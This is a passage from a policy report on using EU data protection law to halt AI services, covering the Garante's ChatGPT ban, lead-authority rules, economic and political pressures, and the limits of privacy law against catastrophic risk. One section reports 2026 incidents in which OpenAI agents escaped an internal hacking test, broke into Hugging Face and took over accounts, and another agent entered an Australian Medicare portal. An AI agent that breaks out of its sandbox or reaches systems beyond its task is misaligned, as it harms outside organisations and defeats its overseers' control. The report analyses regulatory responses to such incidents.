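The judge mentioned other exceptions, but they are less useful in an emergency. A national authority may handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects only people there. A chatbot used across Europe is unlikely to meet either condition. The national authority may also act if the lead authority declines the case, but waiting for that decision takes time.

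| Situation | Who can order a stop | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has no EU establishment | Any national authority | Its own country | No fixed limit |
| The company has an EU establishment | The lead authority | The whole EU | No fixed limit |
| The company has an EU establishment, and another authority uses the urgency procedure | The authority that sees the urgent need | Its own country | Three months at most |

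A three-month urgent order would have been long enough for the Italian block, which lasted 27 or 28 days, but not for all of the Garante's conditions. An order dated 30 March 2023 would have expired by the end of June, while OpenAI had until 30 September to begin real age verification. Anything that needs longer research, such as stopping a model from making false statements about people, would fit even less well into three months.

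The three-month limit also weakens the authority's bargaining position. In 2023 OpenAI could not count on the ban ending unless it satisfied the Garante. A company facing an order that expires in three months can decide that waiting is cheaper than changing its product, especially if the order covers only one country. To keep restrictions in place for longer, the authority would need the EDPB to order final measures. The EDPB refused Hamburg's request for such measures in 2021.

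It is unclear whether a national order against a company with no EU establishment would survive if the company later set one up. The Garante's order against DeepSeek has no end date, but the Garante also opened an investigation. Under the Rome court's reasoning, that investigation would have to move if DeepSeek set up a subsidiary in another EU country and the authority there recognised it. Whether the ban would then end probably depends on whether the order counts as a final decision, which the judgment does not address.

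### The fine on Character.AI

The Garante has since fined Character Technologies, a US company with no EU establishment that runs Character.AI, a service on which users chat with invented characters. It imposed the €158,000 fine on 3 July 2026, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. The amount is about a hundredth of the fine on OpenAI.

The company had no office in the EU, but its service had been available in Italian since April 2024, which was enough to bring it under the GDPR. The Garante found that the company had not told people, including those who had never used the service, that it had trained its models on their data. The company also did not assess the privacy risks until November 2024, more than two years after launch. In a test in April 2025, a user who gave an age of 15 could register, and the service made the profiles of self-declared minors public by default.

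The Garante ordered the company to make its handling of the training data lawful or delete the data, to fix its age checks, and to make minors' profiles private. The company had 120 days to report back. None of these measures took the service offline, and deleting the training data would not delete the models already trained on it.

In May 2025, during the investigation, Character appointed a representative in Ireland, as the GDPR requires of companies outside the EU that serve people in the EU. This did not give it an Irish lead authority, because that requires an establishment that carries on some of the company's real business, and a representative is only a contact point for regulators and the public.

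The investigation of Character lasted about 20 months, slightly longer than OpenAI's did after the ban. Unlike OpenAI, Character did not acquire an establishment before the Garante finished. Under the Rome court's test, opening a Dublin office now would be too late to undo the July decision, though the company could still challenge it on other grounds. Ireland's regulator would handle any new case over the company's conduct after the move.

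### Choosing a regulator

The judgment gives companies outside the EU a reason to delay opening an office there, and then to open one quickly if a national case goes badly. In the sequence PPC Land describes, a company launches across Europe without an establishment and puts up with any temporary bans. When a fine approaches, it sets up a genuine subsidiary in the country whose regulator it prefers, and every unfinished case moves there.

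Christakis and Monga apply this to DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. If DeepSeek obtained recognition for an EU establishment a month before one authority issued a fine, that fine would be invalid, as would every other pending one. On their reading, the new lead authority might then be unable to punish DeepSeek for what it had done elsewhere before setting up there.

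There is little evidence that OpenAI moved to Ireland to defeat the Garante. It incorporated the Irish company four days after the leak, but it was already preparing to do so when it reported the leak to the DPC. The court made no finding about its motives. OpenAI still had reasons to want a single regulator. When it told users that its Irish company would take over their data from 15 February 2024, ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* noted that the change would replace a "free-for-all" among national authorities with supervision by the DPC.

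Changing regulator also takes time. Almost eleven months passed between OpenAI Ireland's incorporation and its recognition, and a company has to do real business through the subsidiary. A national authority can issue an emergency order within days, long before a company with no subsidiary in place could change regulator. The tactic works best against investigations that take a year or more, which in AI cases so far have been the ones that end in fines.

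A company already established in the EU has already made its choice of regulator. In 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could act alone and without a time limit against OpenAI because the company was not yet established in the EU. Few large US developers are still in that position, since most have their European headquarters in Ireland.

### One regulator or twenty-seven

Defenders of the lead authority system can reply that a single competent regulator can stop something across Europe more easily than 27 separate ones. The best evidence is X's promise in 2024 and the commitments on private messages in 2026, both of which the Data Protection Commission obtained as lead authority. To get the same results country by country, each authority would have had to bring its own case, and companies could have kept using the data wherever one did not.

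The drawback is that much depends on one authority's willingness to act. In an invented example, each of 27 authorities independently has a one in ten chance of ordering a stop in the week after a fault appears. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%, but on average only 2.7 countries are covered. A single lead authority with the same one in ten chance will probably do nothing. Its order would cover the whole Union, though, so the average is also 2.7 countries.

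The better arrangement depends on the harm. If a chatbot mishandles personal data, stopping it in three countries protects the people who live there, and the first order may push the company to fix the fault everywhere. In 2023, OpenAI gave its opt-out form to users across Europe, although only Italy had demanded it. If the danger is that somebody will use a model for a serious attack, blocking it in three of 27 countries achieves very little, and a small chance of blocking it in all of them may be worth more.

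The example also assumes that the lead authority is as ready to act as the others, which critics of the DPC dispute. PPC Land reports that in January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC's refusal to investigate a complaint about Meta filed the day the GDPR took effect in 2018. William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year* reports that, in the fifteen final decisions the DPC summarised for 2025, it issued a reprimand in every case where it found a breach except one, in which it fined TikTok €530 million. But some of those cases concerned individuals' requests to see their data, for which a reprimand may be a reasonable penalty.

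Other authorities have some influence over a lead authority. When the DPC drafted a decision on WhatsApp's privacy notices, several of them objected, and the Board made the DPC increase the fine, which came to €225 million. This procedure can correct a draft that is too lenient, but it has no effect until the lead authority produces one.

If the lead authority does not act in an emergency, several national authorities could use the urgency procedure at the same time, since nothing in it limits its use to one authority. In principle, they could close a service across most of Europe for three months. They would need to agree quickly that the danger was exceptional, issue separate orders under 27 national legal systems, and persuade the Board to extend the measures before they lapsed.

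## Economic cost, political pressure and independence

An order to halt a service can hold up in court and still end for political reasons. Some people lose money while the service is off, and they complain to politicians, who can change the law or choose different regulators. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 was short, but people were arguing about its cost within days, and economists later tried to measure it.

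### What the block did to share prices

The studies of programmers' output measured work on a single website. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked instead at stock prices, which reflect what investors expect companies to earn. They matched each of 228 companies listed in Italy with a company of similar size and profitability in the same industry, elsewhere in the EU or in the UK. The Italian companies were together worth €514.8 billion, or about 73% of the Italian market.

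The researchers could not see which companies used ChatGPT, so they used a measure of exposure from earlier research. It scores how far ChatGPT could do or speed up the tasks in each occupation, and combines those scores by industry. Two industries in the sample counted as highly exposed: information, and professional, scientific and technical services. Finance also scored high, but they left it out of the main analysis because trouble at banks such as Credit Suisse was unsettling financial shares that spring.

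During the ban, the exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than the comparison with the rest of Europe would predict. That figure is the difference between two gaps:

gap in Italy (−4.0%) − gap elsewhere in Europe (+4.7%) = −8.7%

Elsewhere in Europe, exposed companies beat the others by 4.7% over the four weeks. In Italy, they trailed the others by about 4%, calculated from the paper's two figures. More than half of the effect therefore comes from exposed Italian companies missing a rally.

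Other measures of exposure, such as how often managers mentioned AI to investors, gave effects between 6.8% and 9.2%. Young and small companies did about 7% worse than older and larger ones. Bertomeu and colleagues think that ChatGPT had been helping small companies compete with big ones, and that the ban therefore protected the big ones.

The researchers checked two other explanations. Investors might have expected bans elsewhere in the EU, which would have distorted the comparison, but pairing the Italian companies only with British ones gave similar results. Exposed companies might also suffer more from any bad news about Italy, but they did not in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt.

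The exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. If investors had marked them down because their staff had lost a useful tool, prices should have risen when the tool came back. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban left a lasting doubt about how Italy would treat AI. Unrelated news about a few large companies could also have held down the overall result, since the calculation gives more weight to companies with a higher market value.

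The ban had no clear effect on the Italian market as a whole. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024), a survey of generative AI's economic effects, cites Bertomeu and colleagues as finding that the ban cut the value of the whole market by about 2.5%, which would be roughly €13 billion for the companies in the 2023 sample. The 2.5% figure probably comes from an earlier draft of their paper, and the October 2023 version does not support it.

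The researchers also looked at financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Analysts based in Italy became about 11% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month than analysts abroad who covered the same company. The sample was small, with 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, added a test with software that detects AI-written text. The test indicated that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. Their forecasts also became less accurate.

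### What four weeks can show about cost

Share prices measure investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Bertomeu and colleagues say that their results do not measure the damage to the Italian economy or the value of privacy to the people the ban protected. The sample also leaves out private companies, which include most small firms.

The 9% cannot be scaled up to estimate the cost of a longer stop. Most people expected ChatGPT to come back, so investors were pricing in a short interruption. A year-long ban might have cost exposed companies much more, but perhaps less than twelve times as much, because people would have had time to set up a VPN or switch to another product. A regulator could learn from this study who is likely to complain first, but little about what stopping a model for a year would cost.

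The losses from Italy's ban on ChatGPT, as far as anybody has measured them, fell on technology companies, especially young ones. Their founders speak to journalists and ministers, so they matter politically even if the total cost is small. The people whose data OpenAI had scraped were far more numerous, but each had little at stake, and most probably did not know they were affected.

### Reactions in Italy

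Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister and leader of the League party, called the order "disproportionate" on Instagram, according to iTnews Asia's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*. According to Neowin's *Italian deputy Prime Minister calls ChatGPT block excessive*, he accepted that regulators and legislators should set rules for new technology but thought it wrong to block the work of people in business and research, and he hoped ChatGPT would return quickly. He also warned that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe.

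Founders made much the same case. The Next Web's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban sets a worrying precedent for EU startups* (2023) quoted Daniele Servadei, who founded the e-commerce company Sellix in Bologna and feared a "chilling effect" on AI investment in Italy and beyond. Simone Basso of the travel company WeRoad said consumers could use a VPN, but companies that had built products on ChatGPT's technology faced uncertainty and would put other markets first. He grouped the order with Italian decisions on lab-grown meat and 5G networks, which did not involve the Garante.

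Legal critics objected to the reasoning more than to the cost. Pollicino and De Gregorio noted that the order did not explain how the Garante had weighed users' freedom to use ChatGPT against their privacy. They thought the other members of the Garante's panel should have taken part earlier.

The order also had defenders. The commentator Ruben Razzante called it timely in the title of his article, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno* (2023). In *Generative AI needs more than a light touch* (2023), the labour law professors Aloisi and De Stefano argued that the Garante had only applied the GDPR, which binds foreign companies serving Europeans as well as European ones. They blamed OpenAI for the loss of service, comparing it to a carmaker that stops selling cars in a country instead of fitting seat belts after the transport authority says they are missing.

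The comparison is only partly fair. The order took effect at once, and a company cannot immediately write a new privacy policy, choose a legal ground and build an age gate, so any lawful response had to begin with some kind of stop. Aloisi and De Stefano's argument about what came next is stronger, because OpenAI met the main conditions in under three weeks and nothing had prevented it from doing the same work before the launch.

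### Whether pressure ended the ban

The Garante's explanation for lifting the ban is that OpenAI complied. Its press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), said that it would suspend the ban only once OpenAI had met the conditions, because the matter would then no longer be urgent. ChatGPT came back on the day OpenAI reported that it had met them. The Garante kept investigating for another year and a half and then imposed a fine, which it would be unlikely to do if it had decided to drop the matter to please ministers.

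The panel could also have given in by letting the president's urgent order lapse, but it ratified the order on 8 April, after Salvini and others had publicly attacked it.

Pressure could still have affected the terms. The Garante asked mostly for things that OpenAI could deliver quickly, accepted whatever age users typed in, and did not restore the ban when OpenAI missed later deadlines. It also set its terms much faster than it did for Replika, which attracted far less political attention. But Replika's problem was harder to fix, and its maker had fewer lawyers and engineers to propose a solution, so comparing the two cases doesn't show how much of the difference in speed was due to pressure.

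The evidence does not settle whether criticism influenced the Garante's decisions. OpenAI's compliance explains when ChatGPT returned, but only the Garante's members could say whether they would have set stricter conditions under less criticism. Neither the order nor the press releases mention the criticism.

### Pressure from Washington

In 2023 the critics were mostly Italian. Since 2025 the US government has objected to European digital rules repeatedly, and has linked its objections to trade:

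- On 11 February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. He complained that the GDPR burdened smaller companies with legal costs and the risk of large fines.
- On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that hurt American companies.
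- On 25 August 2025, four days after the EU and the US published a joint statement on a trade deal, Trump threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.
- On 16 December 2025 the office of the US Trade Representative named European companies, among them SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the US if the EU did not change course.

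In November 2026, Clubic (2026) still mentioned the pressure when introducing an interview about the GDPR reform. The tariff threats mainly concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms. They did not single out orders by privacy regulators, but the August 2025 wording was broad enough to cover them. A European order that took an American developer's best model offline would be a much more obvious target than a cookie fine.

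### The proposal to relax the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs, and the Commission estimated savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. The proposal followed months of threats from Washington, but European governments and official reports on competitiveness had also been calling for simpler rules for their own reasons. The order of events alone can't show whether US or European pressure mattered more.

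For AI, the main change is the new article on legitimate interests, numbered 88c in the Commission's draft and 88bis in the text the member states agreed in October 2026. Supporters say it gives companies certainty about a legal basis many of them already use. Helen McEntee, an Irish minister speaking for the member states, said the package would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", The Brussels Times reported. People would keep a right to object to the use of their data. The member states also added safeguards to an exemption that would let AI developers process some sensitive data, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

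The privacy group noyb replies that the safeguards in the AI article merely repeat existing GDPR duties. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb also objects that the new article would permit processing because a company uses a particular technology, whereas the GDPR permits it for particular purposes, such as preventing fraud. A company could then justify personalised advertising, for which it now needs consent, by running it through an AI system.

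Critics also doubt the economic case for the proposed changes. Most European companies have neither the data nor the capital of their American rivals, so noyb expects the largest US companies to gain most. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, an expert contribution of September 2026, Berjon argues that companies invest where they can rely on the rules, and that many of the changes would make Europe's rules less reliable. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital rights network EDRi, told Clubic that the Commission had never shown that the problems came from the law rather than from weak enforcement. The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment, according to netzpolitik.org's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

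The reform is still a proposal, which the European Parliament was discussing in mid-November 2026. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores each one by its effect on privacy. The Paypers, citing noyb, reports that most of the centre-right favours looser rules, the centre-left wants to keep the present ones, and the far right has increasingly opposed the proposals. If the law passes, opponents can ask the EU's Court of Justice to strike it down.

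### Which past interventions the reform would affect

If the new article had been in force in March 2023, and if noyb's reading of it is right, the Garante would have had a weaker complaint, or none, about the legal ground for training ChatGPT. Its other three complaints would have stood, so it could probably have issued much the same order.

Ireland's DPC would lose more if the law presumed that companies' interest in training came first. It had questioned whether legitimate interests justified Meta's training plans, and that objection would be much harder to make. The companies that promised in December 2026 not to train on private messages could also ask the DPC to release them from that promise.

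Another amendment could make a fault harder to discover. According to Lewis Silkin, companies would have to report a data breach only if it was likely to create a high risk for people, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. A company might decide that a leak like ChatGPT's in March 2023 fell below that threshold. Newspapers reported that leak, but they don't learn of every one.

### Two kinds of independence

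Article 52 of the GDPR requires each data protection authority to act with "complete independence". Its members may not take instructions, must stay free from direct or indirect outside influence, and may not hold an incompatible job. The member state must give the authority enough money, staff and premises, let it choose its own staff, and audit its spending only in ways that do not affect its independence.

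The Commission is also independent on paper, since the EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from any government. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through one of its own departments, the AI Office. Unlike data protection authorities, it also negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU.

| | Data protection authority | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
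| Who may give it instructions | Nobody | No government |
| Who can remove its members early | Its own state, for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify | The European Parliament, by dismissing all the commissioners at once |
| Who controls its budget | Its own state | The European Parliament and the member states |
| Other work | Privacy complaints and advice | Trade talks, competition cases, proposing laws |
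| Who has to answer a tariff threat | Other people, mainly the Commission | The same commissioners who enforce the law |

The European Commission both enforces competition law and negotiates trade, and a case against Google in September 2025 shows how these roles can conflict. The Commission planned to fine the company over its advertising technology, but press reports said that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected while the EU was waiting for the US to lower its tariffs on cars. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, on 5 September, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. Because the delay was short and the fine went ahead, the case is weak evidence that trade pressure stops enforcement, but a few days could matter a lot in a fast-moving emergency. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, differs from the Commission in that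 no trade official votes on its panel.

The Commission also has advantages. Unlike any privacy regulator, it can answer a tariff with a tariff, and it acts for a market of about 450 million people. If an American president threatened to punish Italy for an order by the Garante, the pressure would fall on a government that could not lawfully withdraw the order. That might make the threat pointless, or make the government look for other ways to deal with the regulator.

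### Whether independence made the Italian order possible

Independence clearly helped the Garante in 2023. A deputy prime minister objected to its order on Instagram but could do nothing more. If the Garante had been part of a ministry, a call from the minister might have ended the ban that week. Bertomeu sees this independence as a fault. In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), he complains that the Garante acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials", and argues that regulators should always weigh costs and benefits and ask for public input first. Such a process would have given the Garante a stronger mandate but delayed its order.

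But independence does not explain why only Italy ordered a stop, since the French, Spanish and German authorities had the same legal protection and investigated the same product. The Garante also had a president who could sign an order alone and a habit of ordering stops before investigating fully. Independence matters when the regulator wants a stop and the government does not, but a government can also order one itself, as the US government did against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

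A sceptic can reply that such a stop will not last, because politicians set the regulator's budget, write its law and choose its next members. Hungary went further in 2012, when it replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ended his term early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, but by then the new authority had been running for more than two years.

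Politicians can rein in a regulator in the long run by appointing new members or changing the law, but both methods are slow. Italy's parliament elects the Garante's four members for a single seven-year term, and the panel that ratified the ChatGPT order had been in office since 2020. The part of the Digital Omnibus that postponed some of the AI Act's duties had wide support but still took just over seven months from proposal to adoption, and the GDPR part has been under discussion for more than a year. After its ChatGPT order, the Garante also acted against DeepSeek, Replika and Character.AI.

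An independent regulator facing a hostile government could probably keep a service offline for some months, as long as the courts did not intervene. That would be enough time to examine a fault and, in many cases, fix it. A ban meant to last until researchers solve a hard safety problem could last years, and the regulator would need politicians willing to defend it.

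## Whether privacy law fits catastrophic risk

Even a regulator free from political pressure needs a legal ground for every order. For a data protection authority, that ground is a company's processing of personal data in breach of the GDPR. Catastrophic risk depends instead on what a model can do and who can use it.

A chatbot tuned to imitate a private person from messages she never agreed to share plainly breaks data protection law, but it endangers almost nobody else. A data protection authority could stop it within days. A model trained on virus genomes might help someone make a more infectious virus, but the authority would have no power over it if its developer had never handled personal data.

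Large general-purpose models are trained on text full of names, and their users type in personal details, so a privacy regulator nearly always has some reason to examine them. It is less clear what the regulator can do about a danger that has nothing to do with this personal data.

Privacy law does take some dangers into account. When a company relies on legitimate interests, the authority weighs the company's interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses. The EDPB says that the authority may consider risks to people's safety from malicious use of the model, such as deepfakes, phishing and disinformation, and may ask what controls the developer has against misuse.

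An ambitious authority could try to add biological weapons to that list, but it would struggle to show the link to anyone's data. Deleting Anna's old forum posts from the training set, for example, would not make her any safer from a biological attack, which would endanger her as much as anyone else. The authority also weighs interests only where the company relies on legitimate interests, and on noyb's reading, the proposed GDPR article on AI would decide most of that weighing in the company's favour.

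### When a model counts as anonymous

An authority can act against a model's weights only if they contain personal data. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, that depends on how likely it is that anyone could extract such data from the model.

The likelihood of extraction has to be insignificant for every person in the training set, not just on average. If a hypothetical set mentions 100 million people and the developer can rule out extraction for 99.999% of them, 1,000 people remain exposed. The authority considers how much time and money an attacker would need, what technology is available, and whether the developer has tested the model against known attacks. One such attack, membership inference, tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks tested.

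The developer has to document all this. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything.

The Board also distinguishes between a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways, and an internal one that only employees can use. An authority may accept less testing and less resistance to attack for the internal model. That makes sense for privacy, but it also means that a model its developer considers too dangerous to release is more likely to count as anonymous and so fall outside the GDPR.

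If the developer trained the model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the later use is unlawful too. The unlawful training counts against a company that relies on legitimate interests. The authority expects any other company that runs the model to check its origins, and to check more thoroughly when running it poses a greater risk to the people in the training data. The earlier breach stops affecting whether the model can be run lawfully only if the developer anonymizes the model.

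National law can be stricter. Italy's privacy code, for instance, forbids the use of data that somebody has processed in breach of the rules.

A developer ordered to erase its model may therefore be able to avoid erasure by removing the personal data from the weights. That may be very hard, but success would leave the model's knowledge of chemistry or computer networks intact. The factors an authority weighs before ordering erasure, such as the gravity of the breach and the volume of personal data, don't include the model's abilities either. An authority could therefore be justified in erasing a harmless model full of private medical histories but have no case against a dangerous model that contains no personal data.

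### Five dangerous situations

The table applies the law to five situations that worry people who study catastrophic risk. It assumes the developer is based outside the EU but sells its products there.

| Situation | Does it involve personal data? | Can an EU authority act? | What could it order? | Would that remove the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot helps users make a biological weapon | Yes, in users' chats and almost certainly in the training text | Yes, if the company offers it in the EU | A stop to the service or, at the extreme, erasure of the model | Only where the order applies and while it lasts, unless the developer erases every copy |
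| A model finds and exploits software flaws | Some, most of which the developer could remove | Yes, as far as personal data is involved | Limits on the use of that data | No |
| An agent breaks into an outside organisation during testing | Sometimes, depending on what it reaches | Unclear if the test takes place outside the EU | Deletion of the personal data it took | No, because it could break in somewhere else |
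| Somebody steals the weights | Only if the weights are not anonymous | Yes against the developer, hardly against the thief | Better security, and warnings to the people affected | No, because the thief keeps the copy |
| The developer uses a dangerous model only internally | Perhaps, in staff prompts or the weights | Doubtful if it runs the model outside the EU | Limits on any personal data involved | Probably not |

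A privacy order would help most in the biological weapon scenario. If Ireland's DPC closed a chatbot across the EU because its developer had trained it on private messages, people in the EU could no longer ask it about pathogens, unless they used a VPN. But the order would be tied to the privacy breach, so once the developer had retrained the model without the messages, the DPC would have to let it back, even though it could still answer questions about pathogens. The Garante's nine conditions for ChatGPT in 2023 dealt with privacy notices, objections to data use, errors about people, age checks and a publicity campaign. OpenAI could have met all nine even if ChatGPT explained how to culture anthrax to any adult who asked.

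An authority has weaker grounds for acting against a model that attacks software. Public code contains some personal data, such as programmers' names and email addresses, but if an authority objected to its use, the developer could remove it without making the model worse at finding flaws.

### The agents that got out in 2026

AI agents have already broken into other organizations' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that OpenAI had switched off some safety filters for the test and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face disclosed it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June another OpenAI agent, while researching public spending on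 medicine, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The Hugging Face break-in probably involved some personal data. The company found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. The agents also took over four accounts with outside services, according to KultureGeek's *La cyberattaque IA d'OpenAI a visé plusieurs groupes*. Newsit's *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek summary of a Reuters report, reports that a researcher found signs that the agents had controlled two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May.

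The Australian break-in may not have involved personal data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence the agent opened patient records. If that is right, an AI agent can hack a government website without processing personal data, and a privacy regulator would have no grounds to act.

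Even when an agent reaches personal data, most of the duties fall on the organisation it attacked. Breach notification works exactly as it would after an attack by a person, so Hugging Face would have to report any breach of its users' data (Mondaq). But a victim can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and the Australian government had not noticed the Medicare break-in. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, through a public mailbox (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*). The GDPR's 72-hour rule would not have prevented this delay, because it does not require a company to warn the victim when its agent breaks in somewhere.

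An authority that wanted to act against OpenAI itself would face two legal problems. First, OpenAI may not count as a controller, which decides how data is used, because it says it neither instructed nor foresaw what its agents did. Second, the GDPR may not apply geographically, because an agent that breaks into a server is not offering services to people in the EU. The DPC could argue that OpenAI's tests are part of the business that its Irish subsidiary sells, but no authority is known to have tried this.

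### Who responded

No privacy regulator is known to have opened a case or issued an order over either break-in. Other bodies responded:

- In Australia the prime minister's department led a taskforce, with the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and the national AI safety institute. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*, which lists these members, mentions no privacy regulator. It reports that officials were considering whether to refer the matter to the police.
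- OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October and described new internal controls, according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.
- Fifteen US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in, reported Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
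- The European Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had got into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, attributes this to Euronews, which reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies handed over voluntarily insufficient.

A formal inquiry into OpenAI's agents would probably have become public, since the DPC announced its inquiry into Grok's sexualised images within weeks of the first reports. Hugging Face may still have filed a confidential breach report, and the DPC does much of its work with companies in private.

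The DPC dealt with AI agents that autumn, but its concern was companies training on the messages that agents read. In its report on supervision up to 2025, it mentions talks with five companies about launching agents in the EU. According to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the shortcomings it had noticed by then were unclear explanations of how the agents used personal data, how they worked and how they might affect users' rights. A company could explain all of that clearly and still have an agent that breaks out of its test environment.

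### Stolen weights and internal models

If the weights contain personal data, stealing them is a personal data breach, and the developer must report it. The EDPB wants authorities to consider whether outsiders might gain unintended access to a model. A developer might show that an internal model is anonymous because only trusted staff can query it, yet the same weights might count as personal data once stolen, because a thief can attack them on his own computer for as long as he likes.

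A privacy regulator can do more before a model's weights are stolen than after. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure, so an authority that considered the weights to be personal data could order the developer to protect them better. That would reduce a serious danger and be a proper use of the regulator's power. After a theft, the regulator can fine the developer or make it warn people, but the thief will ignore any order to delete the weights.

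Internal use is the hardest of the five situations for a privacy regulator. One of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, KultureGeek reports. OpenAI itself switched the prototype off after taking responsibility for the incident. The DPC would probably have missed such a model, because companies come to the DPC when they want to launch a product in the EU. An authority could demand information about an internal model if it knew to ask, but the developer could reply that the weights are anonymous, that staff use the model only on code, and that the model runs in California.

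### Privacy powers as an emergency brake

There is still a reasonable case for turning to a privacy regulator if a dangerous model is already on sale. Every EU country has an authority with the power to limit processing, so no new law is needed. Authorities can act quickly and without a hearing, as the Garante did in 2023. Almost every large model involves personal data, and an authority needs only one serious breach of data protection law to act.

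The DPC may not need a formal order to pause a launch. According to A&O Shearman, it may ask a company to pause if the company's documents make general claims of compliance without evidence. If the company refuses, the DPC can use its formal powers.

The GDPR also has an advantage over the newer AI Act, since it makes no general exception for testing. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers doubt that it covers the summer's break-ins. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the act could apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. A privacy regulator can avoid that argument if personal data is involved and the company is within its reach.

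On this view, a data protection order only has to halt an AI service for a few weeks or months while a government or the AI Office prepares an order on proper grounds. The EDPB notes that measures under the GDPR do not prevent other authorities from acting under the AI Act, so one regulator could take over from the other. The plan works only if another authority is ready to take over, and only for a service that people in the EU use. It would not affect a model that its developer runs only in its own data centre.

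### Objections to the brake

European courts can annul a measure if an authority used its power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for. Data protection authorities exist to protect people when their data is processed and to let that data move freely within the EU. If the DPC closed a chatbot, citing an unclear privacy notice, when its real concern was biological weapons, the company would argue in court that the DPC had misused its power, and any email in which officials discussed the weapons would be evidence against the DPC.

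Defenders of using privacy law to halt frontier AI can argue that an unclear privacy notice is a real breach and that authorities may choose which breaches to pursue first. This is a good argument for opening a case, but a less convincing one for ordering a complete stop, because the authority has to justify that order by the harm to people's privacy.

The DPC is wary of stretching data protection law. ITPro reports that the regulator has noticed people using the law in place of moral or social norms, even where it may not be the best one to use. Its example was the making of sexualised images without consent. The DPC had nevertheless opened an inquiry into X over such images that February. It had a proper ground because images of real people are personal data, but it would have a much weaker one for an inquiry into whether an AI model helps people make nerve agents.

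Proportionality is a problem even if the authority acts in good faith, because every measure must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate to the breach. If a developer's privacy notice leaves out one source of training data, and its model also gives usable advice on making nerve gas, the proportionate response to the notice is a deadline for rewriting it. The authority can't consider the nerve gas advice when deciding how far to go, even though it is the greater danger. A breach involving private messages or children's data would justify a stronger order, but the most dangerous model would also have the worst privacy breach only by chance.

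Critics also doubt that privacy regulators have the expertise to assess catastrophic risk. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes biologists, secure premises and close access to the model. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025. It received 16,160 new cases that year, 45% more than in 2024, and took longer to deal with them (McGinley, 2026, *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2025*). Most were queries and complaints from the public that were unrelated to AI models.

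Privacy regulators do have some knowledge of the technology. France's authority, the CNIL, runs a tool for tracing which published models derive from which others, and this would help anyone trying to follow an open-weight model as it spreads. Legal 500 reports that AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's contacts with large technology companies in 2025. But these skills concern data and where models come from, and staff could not use them to judge whether a recipe for a toxin works.

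A data protection authority could order a halt without knowing how to assess a model's safety, relying on a warning from an AI safety institute. It would need that expertise later, to decide whether the developer had made the model safe enough to return. Strictly, it would not even be allowed to consider that question, because it could keep the service closed only over the privacy breach.

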